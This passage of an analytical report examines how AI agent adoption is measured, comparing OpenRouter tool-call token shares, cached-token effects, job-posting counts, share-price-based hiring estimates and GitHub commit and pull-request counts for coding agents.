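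| June 2025 | 9.68 | 0.82 | 8.86 | 8.5% |
| September 2025 | 21.42 | 1.82 | 19.60 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.01 | 5.60 | 20.41 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 76.89 | 38.90 | 37.99 | 50.6% |
| June 2026 | 188.34 | 120.16 | 68.18 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 | 483.26 | 371.10 | 112.16 | 76.8% |

The first and last rows are incomplete. Agentic tokens first appear in the data on 18 January 2025, so if the January total covers the whole month, the real share was about 0.7%. The September 2026 figures stop after 27 days.

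Agentic tokens on OpenRouter increased about 200-fold between September 2025 and September 2026. Other tokens increased nearly sixfold, so agentic traffic added to other traffic rather than replacing it.

The agentic share stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% from June to September 2025 and then rose every month. Borri and colleagues point out that the rise followed the 29 September release of Claude Code 2.0, a release they use to study effects on hiring. But the share had reached only 11.8% by November and then rose to 44.8% by February 2026, so later models and products may have contributed more than Claude Code 2.0 did.

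Public commits provide a rough check on this growth. Kinlan estimates that the share of GitHub commits signed by Claude Code grew nearly sevenfold between late September 2025 and mid-March 2026. OpenRouter's agentic share rose sixfold between September and March. Real growth is the most likely reason that both rose so fast, because the two measures have different weaknesses. For example, a change in commit signatures wouldn't affect OpenRouter's records.

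Aubakirova and colleagues had already concluded in December 2025 that the typical request was part of an agent-like loop. They cited several trends on OpenRouter:

- Models designed to reason step by step had grown from a negligible share of tokens to more than half.
- The average prompt had lengthened from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000.
- Programming had grown from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50%.
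- Tool calls had become more common.

Of these, only tool calls are direct evidence of agents. A reasoning model can answer a single question, and a long prompt may just contain a long document. Only 11.8% of tokens in November 2025 belonged to responses that ended in a tool call, so the conclusion was premature.

### The spike of May 2025

In May 2025 the agentic share doubled to 15.4%, and in June it fell back to 8.5%. The token counts suggest a one-month surge of about 0.8 trillion agentic tokens. May's count was 1.51 trillion, compared with a midpoint of 0.71 trillion between April's and June's counts.

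The extra 0.8 trillion tokens recorded as tool calls were probably real traffic that appeared and disappeared within a few weeks. If OpenRouter had mistakenly recorded ordinary responses as tool calls, other tokens should have dipped by a similar amount, but they rose steadily from 7.69 trillion in April to 8.35 trillion in May and 8.86 trillion in June.

The agentic share in early 2025 may reflect the habits of a few large customers, because use of OpenRouter is very uneven. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) report in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, an earlier paper based on the same platform, that the average account used 15.9 million tokens over its lifetime, while the median account used only about 289,000. An extra 0.8 trillion agentic tokens in September 2026 would have changed the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

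### Does OpenRouter carry 2% of the world's tokens?

Both papers estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the tokens used worldwide. The earlier one explains the estimate in a footnote. OpenRouter was handling about 100 trillion tokens a month in May 2026, and Google had announced 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) a month at its annual developer conference. The paper allows for other large providers and estimates a world total of 5 to 7 quadrillion a month, so OpenRouter's share would be 1.4 to 2%.

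Only Google's part of the world total is a published figure. The 1.8 to 3.8 quadrillion added for everyone else is a rough guess, although the paper says the total also fits projections by the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

The 2% figure for OpenRouter's share of the world total was probably out of date by the autumn. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reconstructs OpenRouter's weekly traffic from 437 archived copies of its public rankings and from its data service. That traffic had reached 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, or about 700 trillion a month. If that were still 2% of the world total, the total would be 35 quadrillion tokens a month.

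Google's figures make this hard to believe. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, 40% more than three months earlier. That is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, only twice OpenRouter's total.

If world traffic grew as fast as Google's API traffic between May and October, it rose from 5–7 quadrillion to about 9–12 quadrillion, and OpenRouter's share was 6–8%. This is only an illustration, because other companies may have grown faster than Google. Google's and OpenRouter's totals also overlap, since a request that OpenRouter forwards to Google can appear in both.

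### Two thirds of tokens, a quarter of requests

OpenRouter sorted about 0.1% of its users' requests by task between 14 June and 11 October 2026. The next table summarises the results Borri and colleagues report.

| Type of task | Share of requests | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, such as running a workflow | 13.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 48,282 |
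| Coding | 10.8% | 33.2% | 27.1% | 61,007 |
| Extracting or converting data | 18.8% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 6,783 |
| Other, such as classification and roleplay | 56.7% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 9,477 |

Agent and coding tasks together used 66.5% of the tokens but made up only 24.5% of the requests. These requests averaged about 54,000 tokens each, compared with 8,800 for all other requests.

From July to September, 73% of all tokens belonged to responses that ended in a tool call, more than the combined share of agent and coding tasks. If the sample is representative, some tool calls must have come from other tasks. If the responses with tool calls were as long as the average agent or coding request, they made up about 27% of all responses.

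Agent and coding work makes up a smaller share of tasks than of requests, because an agent makes several requests to finish one task. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about six. If every agent and coding task on OpenRouter took six requests and every other task took one, agent and coding tasks would make up about 5% of all tasks. If the others took two requests each, the share would be about 10%. The true figure depends on the mix of tasks, but agent and coding work could easily account for two thirds of the tokens and only a tenth of the tasks.

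Token counts also overstate growth in use because requests have become longer. OpenRouter's daily tokens increased twentyfold between November 2025 and September 2026. The average request had about 5,400 tokens in late 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, and 19,838 in the 2026 sample, so the number of requests grew only about five and a half times.

The sample suggests that agents do a lot of work besides programming, since agent tasks used as many tokens as coding. However, the largest agent category, "workflow execution", doesn't identify the field of work, so it could include both processing insurance claims and releasing new versions of an app.

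OpenRouter's earlier classification by subject may be even less reliable for agents, because it used at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The agent that Ding and colleagues tested puts standing instructions about its role and tools before the user's task. If other agents do the same, a request to a coding agent to plan a holiday could be classified as programming.

### Counting the same text many times

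An agent's requests are long mainly because the model doesn't retain earlier ones. Ding and colleagues explain that each request therefore repeats the standing instructions and the whole conversation so far.

Suppose the first request has 10,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000 to the next request. The total number of tokens sent is:

**requests × first prompt + tokens added per step × requests × (requests − 1) ÷ 2**

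With 20 requests, this gives 200,000 + 380,000 = 580,000 tokens, although the agent has sent only 48,000 tokens of distinct text. Doubling the number of requests to 40 more than triples the total, to 1.96 million.

The model writes very little of this traffic. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received an average of 164,597 tokens per task and generated 1,635.

Providers reduce the cost of rereading with a cache, which stores text the model has already processed. Most providers charge the highest price for output, less for new input and a discounted price for cached text, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) puts the discount at about 90% on the APIs of Anthropic and OpenAI. It therefore lists cached tokens separately and warns against treating them as the same amount of computing as other tokens.

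The engineer studied by Vartziotis and colleagues used 992.5 million tokens in ten weeks, of which 94.8% were cached text and only 0.4% were output. If reading cached text cost a tenth as much as new input, writing to the cache cost the same as new input, and output cost five times as much, all the tokens together would cost as much as about 161 million tokens of new input. The raw total would then overstate the cost about sixfold.

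A cached token still requires some computing, because the model uses the stored text as it generates output. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that the cached text increased energy use by a factor of 6.7, but nobody has tested their energy model on prompts this long.

Working habits also affect the token count. Average cached text per request grew from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last tenth, so an engineer who starts a new session for each task could do the same work with far fewer tokens.

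Cached text had grown to between 40% and 50% of all tokens on OpenRouter by April 2026, according to the earlier paper by Borri and colleagues. Excluding it could considerably change the agentic share, which was 52.2% in the last full week of their data. If 45% of all tokens were cached and all the cached text belonged to agentic requests, agents would account for only about 13% of the remaining tokens. If cached text was spread evenly across all requests, the share would still be 52%. The true figure is probably between the two, since agents reread more than other users.

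Token totals are a poor guide to the number of people using agents because use per person varies widely. One engineer used about 14 million tokens a day, and about one million people working this way could produce all of OpenRouter's agentic traffic for September 2026. The median account in the earlier OpenRouter data used about 79,000 tokens per active day, and at that rate it would take 173 million people to produce the same traffic.

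Companies that count tokens from logs on their own computers face further problems. Claude Code's main log repeats the token count for each part of a response, so adding up the entries counts some tokens several times. The log also misses most of the work done by subagents, which are separate copies of the assistant with their own conversations, because it records only each subagent's last request. Vartziotis and colleagues found the full records and calculated that the main log understated the subagents' tokens tenfold. Providers avoid both problems because they receive every request.

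### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter is useful mainly to people who want to compare or combine models. Seven in ten accounts use models from at least two providers, and the average account uses more than five models. Borri and colleagues warn in their earlier paper that the data probably overrepresent developers and other sophisticated users. Many accounts are also short-lived, with a median of three days of activity.

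OpenRouter's data doesn't include people who pay a model company directly, such as anyone who uses Claude Code or Codex through a subscription from Anthropic or OpenAI. It also doesn't include models that people run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues note that this is most common with small models, whose overall use could be growing even while their share of OpenRouter's traffic falls.

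Low prices seem to attract much of the traffic. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, are usually much cheaper than closed ones. They handled 48.4% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 13 April 2026 and 69.4% in the sample from June to October. In that sample, a token from a closed model cost about eight times as much on average. A customer with a fixed budget can use many more tokens by switching to an open-weight model, which raises the token count even if the customer gets no more work done.

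Cheap tokens affect spending less than they affect token counts, and the agentic share of spending has risen more slowly than the agentic share of tokens. But spending gives more weight to customers who choose expensive models, so it isn't a neutral measure of work either.

Free offers also complicate the totals. xAI gave away access to one of its coding models for a time, so Aubakirova and colleagues left the company out of a comparison of providers. Free use may also help explain a gap between two published totals. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites 27 trillion tokens a week for March 2026, based on OpenRouter's public rankings, while the monthly figures in Borri and colleagues imply about 17 trillion a week.

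They describe their data as paid use, so the rankings may also include free requests. If free requests explained the whole gap, they would have made up about 36% of the traffic in the rankings. The 27 trillion could also come from an unusually busy week. It is higher than even April's average of 21 trillion a week.

Even the sample of tasks may not be typical of OpenRouter. For the 2025 study, OpenRouter classified prompts only from users who had agreed to share them in exchange for a discount. A hobbyist is more likely to accept such an offer than a bank that handles confidential records. If OpenRouter used the same arrangement in 2026, the table of tasks has the same bias.

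### What the model companies publish

Model companies have much more data than OpenRouter, but they choose which figures to release. Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month is the largest figure in these sources, and most of it probably has little to do with agents. The October figure and its 40% growth imply that the API handled about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in July. Unless API traffic fell between the spring and July, it made up less than a third of the 3.2 quadrillion. The rest presumably came from Google's own products, where a model may write summaries that users didn't request. Neither figure shows how many tokens involved a tool call.

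Companies also have an incentive to publish their fastest-growing numbers. Google's chatbot, the Gemini app, gained 350 million monthly users in a year, an increase of roughly 54% that took it past one billion, according to Rijo. Google's API traffic grew by 40% in three months. An investor who saw only the API figure might think that Google was gaining customers much faster than it was.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, is based on conversations rather than tokens. The earlier paper by Borri and colleagues describes it as a classification of about one million conversations over a short period. This sample can show which tasks people bring to Claude, but not whether total use is growing, because Anthropic chooses how many conversations to analyse. A long agent session may also count the same as a single question. Anthropic benefits commercially from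 evidence that Claude does valuable work, although that alone doesn't make its figures wrong.

Anthropic has also published research on Claude Code, OpenAI on Codex and Perplexity on its own agents. In their labour-market paper, Borri and colleagues point out that each of these studies uses data from a single company. This makes it hard to tell new agent users from customers who have switched products. If 1,000 programmers moved from Codex to Claude Code, Anthropic would record 1,000 new users even though the number of people using agents hadn't changed.

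Website server logs could also help measure the use of agents outside software development. When an agent opens a page to compare prices or book a table, the site's server logs the visit. A company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can add up these visits. Agents that identify themselves are easy to count, but one that works in a person's own browser can look like that person. An agent may also open dozens of pages for one booking, so counting visits overstates the number of tasks, much as counting tokens does. Cloudflare sells tools for managing automated visitors, so it has a reason to draw attention to them.

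## Job postings as evidence of agent use

Job postings are public and cover nearly every kind of work, so they can reveal interest in agents at companies whose code and server logs are private. In 2025, 0.23% of US postings contained a term from a standard list of agent-related skills, up from 0.06% in 2024, according to *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) by Lightcast, a company that collects and sells job-posting data. This share is a poor estimate of how many employers use agents, because most of the roles involve building agents and the list also includes chatbots.

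### Building agents, using them and hiring fewer people

A posting for an engineer who will connect an agent to a bank's customer records shows that the employer, or one of its clients, plans to use an agent. A posting for an accountant who is comfortable with AI tools shows that the employer expects staff to use AI, but those tools could be chatbots rather than agents. Researchers also study declines in postings, since a firm may need fewer people if agents do more of its work.

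A fall in postings doesn't measure adoption, even if agents caused it. Two firms might use agents equally, but one hires fewer programmers while the other expands. A translation agency that uses no AI might stop hiring because its customers now translate documents with AI.

### From advertisement to data point

Lightcast's programs regularly copy new advertisements from job boards and company websites. Lightcast removes up to 80% of them as duplicates, according to its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*. If two advertisements on different sites have the same job title, company and location, Lightcast counts only the first for the next 60 days. An employer that posts the same job every day for a year on different sites therefore adds about six postings.

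Vu and Oppenlaender (2025) removed duplicates differently in *Prompt Engineer*. They compared the wording of LinkedIn postings and kept one from each group of near-identical texts. If a company advertises the same role in ten cities, Lightcast would count ten postings, which is closer to the number of jobs. Vu and Oppenlaender would count one, which is closer to the number of employers interested in the skill.

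Lightcast then searches each posting for skills and uses the surrounding words to resolve ambiguous terms such as "AWS", which can mean Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. "Agent" is even more ambiguous, because it usually means a person. If 2,000 postings were for insurance, estate or call-centre agents and 200 mentioned AI agents, a search for "agent" would return all 2,200, with a precision of 9%.

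### What the agent list includes

Lightcast mostly avoids this problem by searching for phrases such as "AI agents" and "agentic AI". The appendix to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI data, lists all 29 terms in the agent category. They include ChatGPT, Amazon Alexa, "interactive kiosk" and "game AI". They also include the coding agent Cursor, but not Claude Code or Codex.

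The next table groups the ten most common terms, using Stanford HAI's counts for the US. LangGraph is software for building agents. A posting that contains several terms counts once for each.

| Terms | Mentions in 2024 | Mentions in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI, AI agents, agentic systems, multi-agent systems, LangGraph | 3,482 | 44,363 | 12.7-fold |
| ChatGPT, conversational AI, chatbot | 13,281 | 25,948 | 2.0-fold |
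| Microsoft Copilot, Copilot Studio | 1,965 | 9,761 | 5.0-fold |

The whole category grew about fourfold, so including chatbots makes the number of agent-related postings look larger and their growth look slower. Some of the thirteenfold growth in the first row probably reflects a change in vocabulary, since only 151 postings used the phrase "agentic AI" in 2024. An employer hiring someone to build "conversational AI" in 2024 might have described the same job as building "AI agents" in 2025.

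Hatton and Lowney write in the Lightcast article *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* that postings mentioning ChatGPT and chatbots decreased, but Stanford HAI's counts show that they increased. Mentions of ChatGPT rose from 5,535 to 14,376, while its share of the agent category fell from 25% to 16%.

Stanford HAI's chart of these shares is easy to misread. Its title refers to shares of AI job postings, but the 18.9% it gives for "agentic AI" appears to be a share of the agent category. California had 170,881 AI postings, or 17.18% of the US total, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so the US total was about 995,000. The 16,541 postings that mention "agentic AI" are 1.7% of that total. They are 18.9% of about 87,500, which is roughly the size of the agent category.

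Lightcast also changes its list of AI skills. It added 24 for the 2026 edition, which uses more than 300, while its *Emerging skills in AI jobs* uses more than 400. Lightcast applies each new list to old postings as well, so adding a term doesn't create a sudden jump within one edition. But figures from two different editions can show growth that comes only from a longer list.

### The latest counts

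The job-search site Indeed publishes figures on AI in general. Its research team, Indeed Hiring Lab, used nearly 600 keywords to study how employers mention AI. About 4% of US postings on the site mentioned AI in January 2026, according to Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026). In Ireland the share was 11%, which TechBuzz Ireland's *Indeed 2026 Trends Report* (2026) attributes to the country's large technology sector.

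| Source and period | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcast, 2025 | The phrase "agentic AI" | All US postings | 0.04% |
| Lightcast, 2025 | Any of 29 agent-related terms | All US postings | 0.23% |
| Lightcast, 2025 | Any of more than 300 AI skills | All US postings | 2.6% |
| Indeed, January 2026 | Any mention of AI | US postings on Indeed | about 4% |
| Borri and colleagues, 2022–2026 | Phrases such as "AI tools" or "AI-assisted" | Postings by 1,784 listed US companies | 2.3% |
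| LinkedIn | AI engineering skills or an AI job on a member's profile | US members of LinkedIn | 0.88% |

The LinkedIn figure, which Stanford HAI gives as an example, describes workers rather than employer demand. Members choose which skills to list, so someone who learned to build agents at home can add the skill even if no employer has asked for it.

Of these figures, the 2.3% from Borri and colleagues comes closest to measuring expected use, but it covers AI tools of every kind. It is also an average over a period that began in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the current share is probably higher.

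Many mentions of AI in job postings reveal little about the job. Axios, citing Indeed's 2025 research, reports that about a quarter are performative, such as "we are an AI-first company". If the same was true in January 2026, about 3% of US postings mentioned AI in a more meaningful way. The performative share may be different for "agentic", which was a newer and more fashionable word.

Searching only job titles avoids many of these empty mentions. Pawel Adrjan of Indeed Hiring Lab chose titles for this reason, according to Facilities Dive. But title searches miss most of the demand for a skill. Vu and Oppenlaender searched LinkedIn in April 2025 for "prompt engineer" and four established data and AI roles, and only 72 of the 20,662 postings were for prompt engineers. Hatton and Lowney say that a title search would find hardly any of the agent-related jobs in Lightcast's data.

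Job titles can also change meaning. Facilities Dive reports that employers now add "AI" to the titles of long-established jobs that require using it. A rise in the number of AI titles, which could once have meant that more people were building AI, may now mean that more people are using it.

Pooling postings from different sources can also create an apparent trend. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) combined twelve public datasets with a feed of humanitarian jobs and found a sharp rise in AI skills after 2021. Three of the datasets contain only AI jobs. If most of those postings come from recent years, the share of AI skills would rise even if no employer had changed what it asked for.

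### Who advertises for agent skills

Hatton and Lowney found that agent-related postings are mainly for engineers. Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, account for about 30% of these postings but only 12% of all postings. The biggest recruiters include Amazon, Microsoft and the consultancies KPMG and Accenture, which build agents partly to sell.

Job postings can make the wrong company look like the one using agents. If Accenture hires 20 engineers to build an agent for an insurer, all 20 postings appear under Accenture's name, even though the insurer will use the agent. The agent may then handle claims for years without leaving another public trace.

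In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger treat a firm as an adopter once it starts recruiting people to integrate generative AI. According to Borri and colleagues, the paper found that junior employment declined at these firms relative to others. Postings for integration roles are better evidence of adoption than a general mention of AI, because the firm is paying someone to put the technology to use. Researchers can also use the date of the first such posting to compare employment before and after adoption.

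Identifying adopters by their job postings for integration roles misses firms that train existing staff, hire a consultancy or buy a finished product. Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines* reports that 95% of employers on the site had no AI postings at all, and that 1% of companies accounted for 90% of AI postings. If Indeed counted every integration role as an AI posting, this method could identify at most 5% of those employers as adopters. In a 2025 survey that Stanford HAI cites, 88% of organisations said they used AI.

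Some of the firms in the comparison group will therefore be using generative AI too. If AI reduces junior hiring at those firms as well, the comparison understates its effect. The comparison could also overstate the effect if firms start recruiting for integration roles as part of a wider reorganisation that would have cut junior jobs anyway.

### Missing jobs and misleading dates

Lightcast reports that its total is on average 99.1% of the number of openings in the US government's survey of employers. Its coverage of individual jobs could be lower, because surplus advertisements for jobs that nobody intends to fill could offset missing restaurant jobs in the total. Lightcast describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing" rather than of vacancies. An advertisement that disappears may have led to one hire, several or none.

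Coverage is also uneven. According to Stanford HAI, jobs that employers don't advertise online are mostly in small businesses and union hiring halls. Lightcast lists construction and food preparation among the fields it may undercount. An OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, compared Lightcast with official data in four English-speaking countries. The match was considerably better by region than by occupation or industry. The weaker match by occupation is a problem for measuring agent use, which varies greatly between occupations.

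A job posting may appear well before or after a company starts using agents. A company that hires engineers in January to build an agent may not start using it until the autumn, or may abandon the project. Another may have used agents for a year before it mentions them in a posting. Employers may also stop mentioning agents once they are common, so the number of postings that mention them could eventually fall while use keeps rising.

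### Share prices and hiring

Borri and colleagues looked for an effect of agents on hiring without observing which firms use them. They started with the weekly growth of agentic tokens on OpenRouter and measured how each company's share price moved with it:

**weekly share return = constant + agentic exposure × growth in agentic tokens + market sensitivity × market return + unexplained part**

If a company's agentic exposure is 0.02, its shares gain an extra 0.72% in a week when agentic tokens grow by 36%, a typical weekly swing. The researchers estimated each company's exposure every month, using the previous 26 weeks. They then tested whether companies with higher exposure later posted fewer jobs than in the preceding three months.

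The sample consists of Lightcast postings matched to 1,784 listed companies and their subsidiaries. These companies had 34.8 million US postings between January 2022 and July 2026, or 18% of Lightcast's total. The sample excludes private firms and companies that averaged fewer than eight postings a month in 2024.

A separate analysis covers the period after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, with each company's exposure fixed at its level just before the release. The table shows how much lower posting growth was for a company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. All estimates account for industry and company characteristics such as size.

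| Analysis | Over six months | Over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| All available months | 2.11% | 3.20% |
| After the Claude Code release | 4.73% | 4.33% |
| After the release, also accounting for exposure to AI use in general | 4.15% | 3.88% |
| After the release, comparing postings for the same occupation | 3.28% | 3.24% |

Under the 4.15% estimate, a company with the average 2,006 postings over six months would have about 82 fewer. The estimates are imprecise, as the published statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of about 0.7 to 3.5% for the 2.11% figure and 1.6 to 7.8% for the 4.73% figure. Exposure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in posting growth after the release.

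These numbers are differences between companies, so they don't mean that agents reduced US job postings by 2% or 5%. If agents had cut postings equally at every company, the estimated effect would be zero. Six months after the release, average growth was −6.3% in the most exposed quarter of companies and +1.4% in the least exposed quarter. At nine months, the figures were −1.3% and +7.1%, so most of the later gap came from growth at the least exposed companies.

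### Which postings fell

After the release, higher exposure predicted 4.54% lower growth in non-senior postings but had no clear relation to senior ones. Postings that required at least six years of experience did not decline significantly either.

The results don't show that entry-level jobs did worse than mid-level ones, so they don't support the conclusion that agents replaced beginners. The estimated decline was 3.34% for postings that asked for up to one year of experience and 3.55% for those that asked for two or more. For junior titles it was 4.97%, compared with 3.69% for all others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

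Postings that expected people to use AI tools barely declined, while the rest fell by 5.23%. Exposed companies may have been replacing some roles with jobs that involve AI. However, the difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out general AI exposure.

The pattern across industries and occupations is harder to attribute to agents replacing workers. After the release, postings fell most in health, by 6.71%, while the estimate for high technology and telecoms was small and insignificant, even though Claude Code is a coding agent. Postings in occupations whose tasks AI can do also fell no more clearly than other postings on any of the researchers' three measures of AI exposure.

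### What exposure to agents means

Agentic exposure reflects how investors reacted, so it can be high for a company that sells agents or computer chips and low for one that uses agents every day. Investors may also have been right about a company's prospects for reasons unrelated to agents. The researchers found no significant link between exposure and posting growth in any month from January 2024 until the release. That result makes a long-running difference between the companies less likely, but it doesn't rule out another change in autumn 2025 that affected the same companies.

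Twenty-six weeks is also a short period for estimating exposure. If a company's shares typically move by 5% a week for reasons unrelated to the market or to agents, the standard error of its estimated response to a typical swing in token growth would be about 5% ÷ √26, or 1%. By comparison, health companies had the most negative average response of any industry, at only −0.47%.

Random errors would tend to hide a real effect rather than create one, and the results were similar with periods of 20 to 34 weeks. But the errors may not be random. The exposures for the Claude Code analysis come from about April to September 2025, which includes the brief surge in OpenRouter's agentic tokens in May. A company whose shares happened to rise and fall with that surge, perhaps because of news about tariffs or interest rates, would appear exposed to agents.

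Results for closed and open-weight models raise a similar doubt. Exposure to the growth of agentic tokens on closed models predicted 4.67% lower growth in job postings over six months, but exposure to the growth on open-weight models predicted no decline. Closed models may have been better at replacing work, or investors may have paid more attention to news about the companies that make them.

Borri and colleagues checked their measure by searching companies' later financial filings for mentions of AI agents. On average, 5.5% of companies mentioned them over six months, and companies with one standard deviation more exposure were 1.39 percentage points more likely to do so. Exposure also predicted managers' mentions of agents in calls with investors. The researchers excluded sections about risks, which removes some companies that discuss agents only as a threat. But a company can mention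 agents because it sells them or plans to try them, and one that already uses them may have no reason to tell investors.

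## Why the estimates disagree

The main estimates of agent use range from 1.6% to 77%. The table gives an earlier and a later figure from each source where both exist. Dates without a year are in 2026.

| Source | Unit | Denominator and population | Detection | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinlan; powerset-co | Commits | All public commits on GitHub | Claude Code's signature | 4.5% (March) | 4.8% (June) |
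| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits | Non-bot commits in public projects with at least one AI-attributed commit | Bot accounts, message signatures, author names | 1.6% (December 2025) | 6.7% (March) |
| Amplifying, sample | Pull requests | The most recent public pull requests on GitHub | Any agent's public mark | 21% (June) | 17.8% (November) |
| Amplifying, by language | Pull requests | Public pull requests in 32 programming languages | Any agent's public mark | 22% (July) | 30.1% (October) |
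| GitHub | Pull requests | All pull requests on GitHub, very likely including private ones | First draft by an agent that GitHub could detect | 17% (March) | Over 40% (September) |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects | Active public projects from before September 2025 with at least 10 stars | Any file, commit or pull request trace | 26.5% (April) | 31.6% (May) |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects | Newer projects that meet the same thresholds | Any file, commit or pull request trace | 71.8% (April) | None |
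| Borri and colleagues | Tokens | All tokens on OpenRouter | Response ends in a tool call | 50.6% (March) | 76.8% (September) |

Differences in date explain little of this range, since the figures for March and April alone run from 4.5% to 71.8%. But dates still matter when comparing two sources. GitHub's March figure is less than four times Kinlan's for the same month, but its September figure is about nine times Kinlan's March figure.

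### Which gaps are contradictions

Two estimates contradict each other only if they are supposed to measure the same thing. Most of these don't.

| Pair of figures | Main cause of the gap | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% of public commits and 17% of all pull requests, both in March | Unit and population | No |
| About 5% of all public commits and 6.7% of commits in adopting projects, both in March | Denominator | No |
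| 26.5% of older projects and 71.8% of new ones, both in April | Population | No |
| 17% of pull requests in March and over 40% in September | Date | No |
| 28,154 and 850,157 Claude Code commits in the same archive | Detection | No |
| 17.8% and 30.1% of public pull requests, a month apart | Unclear | Probably |
| 1.7-fold and roughly 13-fold growth in Claude Code's signed commits | Missing data | Yes |
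| 1 billion and 12.9 billion GitHub commits in about the same year | Two meanings of "commit" | Yes, as worded |

The gap between 5% and 6.7% is surprisingly small, because leaving out every project without agent commits should raise the share much more. One reason may be that Khosravani and Mockus don't list Copilot's cloud agent in their spring 2026 results, although it had made more commits than any other agent in the previous snapshot. If the 6.7% also leaves out that agent's commits, the figure is too low even for the projects it covers.

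### One week of Claude Code, counted two ways

The choice of unit can change an estimate substantially, even for one product in one week. In the week of 23 November, Amplifying counted 1.9 million public pull requests with Claude Code's mark and 3.8 million signed commits. Claude Code marked about 17.5% of public pull requests at the time but, assuming total public commits had doubled since March, only about 3.3% of public commits.

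The two shares are related as follows:

**share of commits = share of pull requests × agent's commits per pull request ÷ all commits per pull request**

Claude Code had two signed commits for each marked pull request. Public GitHub as a whole had about 10.6 commits for each pull request, because many people and scripts commit changes without opening a pull request. The formula gives 17.5% × 2 ÷ 10.6, or 3.3%.

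Detection also contributes to the gap. One line in the description is enough to mark a whole pull request, while each commit needs its own signature. If only two of the six commits in a marked pull request have a signature, the whole pull request counts as the agent's work, but only a third of its commits do.

### 135,000 commits a day or 5,900

News reports that cite SemiAnalysis say Claude Code made 135,000 public commits a day in early February. Khosravani and Mockus found 886,122 commits from December to April in World of Code, or about 5,900 a day. The first figure is 23 times the second, although both describe Claude Code's commits in public projects.

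Matching the dates widens the gap. If Claude Code's signed commits grew at a steady rate between the two weeks Kinlan counted, in September and March, and then stayed level through April, GitHub search would have returned about 36 million commits for the census's five months. That would be roughly 40 times as many as World of Code contained.

The gap had been much smaller in 2025. That summer, GitHub search returned about 130,000 commits a week, or 560,000 a month, about five times the monthly average in the census's October 2025 snapshot. The gap probably widened because agents did much of their work in new repositories, which the archive had not yet copied. The census also merges copies of projects, which lowers its total, but this would have affected both periods, so it is a less likely reason for the change.

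Khosravani and Mockus report that 15 to 46% of recent commits were missing from their data. If 46% were missing, the true number would be 1.9 times their count. Whole repositories were missing too. The World of Code archive indexes just over 180 million repositories from many hosting sites, whereas GitHub reports that it alone had 395 million public ones by August 2025. The archive's next snapshot should add about 60 million.

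If the missing repositories had as many signed commits on average as the indexed ones, including them would multiply the count by another 2.2. Together, the two corrections would reduce the 23-fold gap to about sixfold.

But the missing repositories probably contain more agent work than the indexed ones, because many of them are new. Rojas reports that among repositories created in 2026, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without. To close the 23-fold gap, the missing repositories would need to average about ten times as many signed commits as the indexed ones. That is plausible if many of the indexed repositories are old and inactive, but nobody has tested it.

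GitHub search probably gives the better estimate of the number of signed commits. Amplifying attributes 188.2 million commits to Claude Code up to the end of November. If we assume steady growth between Kinlan's and Amplifying's weekly counts, the total is about 140 million. The difference is within the 30 to 40% swings that Amplifying reports for such searches. But these figures all seem to come from GitHub search, so they could agree even if the search itself were faulty.

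The two methods disagree most clearly on growth. Between the two snapshots, the monthly average in World of Code rose 1.7-fold, while the search counts rose about thirteenfold over roughly the same period. A researcher who relied on World of Code would therefore have missed most of the increase in Claude Code's public commits.

### What GitHub means by a commit

Estimating total agent use from public traces requires knowing how much of GitHub's activity is public. A simple calculation suggests about a tenth. Kinlan's 27.7 million public commits in a week of September 2025 correspond to about 120 million a month. A year later, GitHub's total was 7.4 billion commits a month, six times the total a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. The earlier total was therefore about 1.23 billion a month, and 9.7% of those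 commits were public.

Two commit figures can be compared only if they define a commit the same way, and published totals for GitHub use several definitions. For example, GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* describes the same 986 million as "code pushes" in the title and "commits" in the text. A push uploads one or more commits, so a developer who makes five commits and uploads them together adds five to a count of commits but one to a count of pushes.

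WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes another total. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026) reports close to 5 billion for 2025. This total includes both the pushes that public projects send and the pushes they receive, and excludes automated activity. A push from a developer in India to a project in Germany could therefore count twice, once for each country.

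Two more figures come from GitHub executives in April 2026. A forum post by eddyg quotes the chief operating officer, and the blog post *Ninety million pull requests* (2026) cites numbers from the chief technology officer.

| Published figure | Period | Monthly average | Source |
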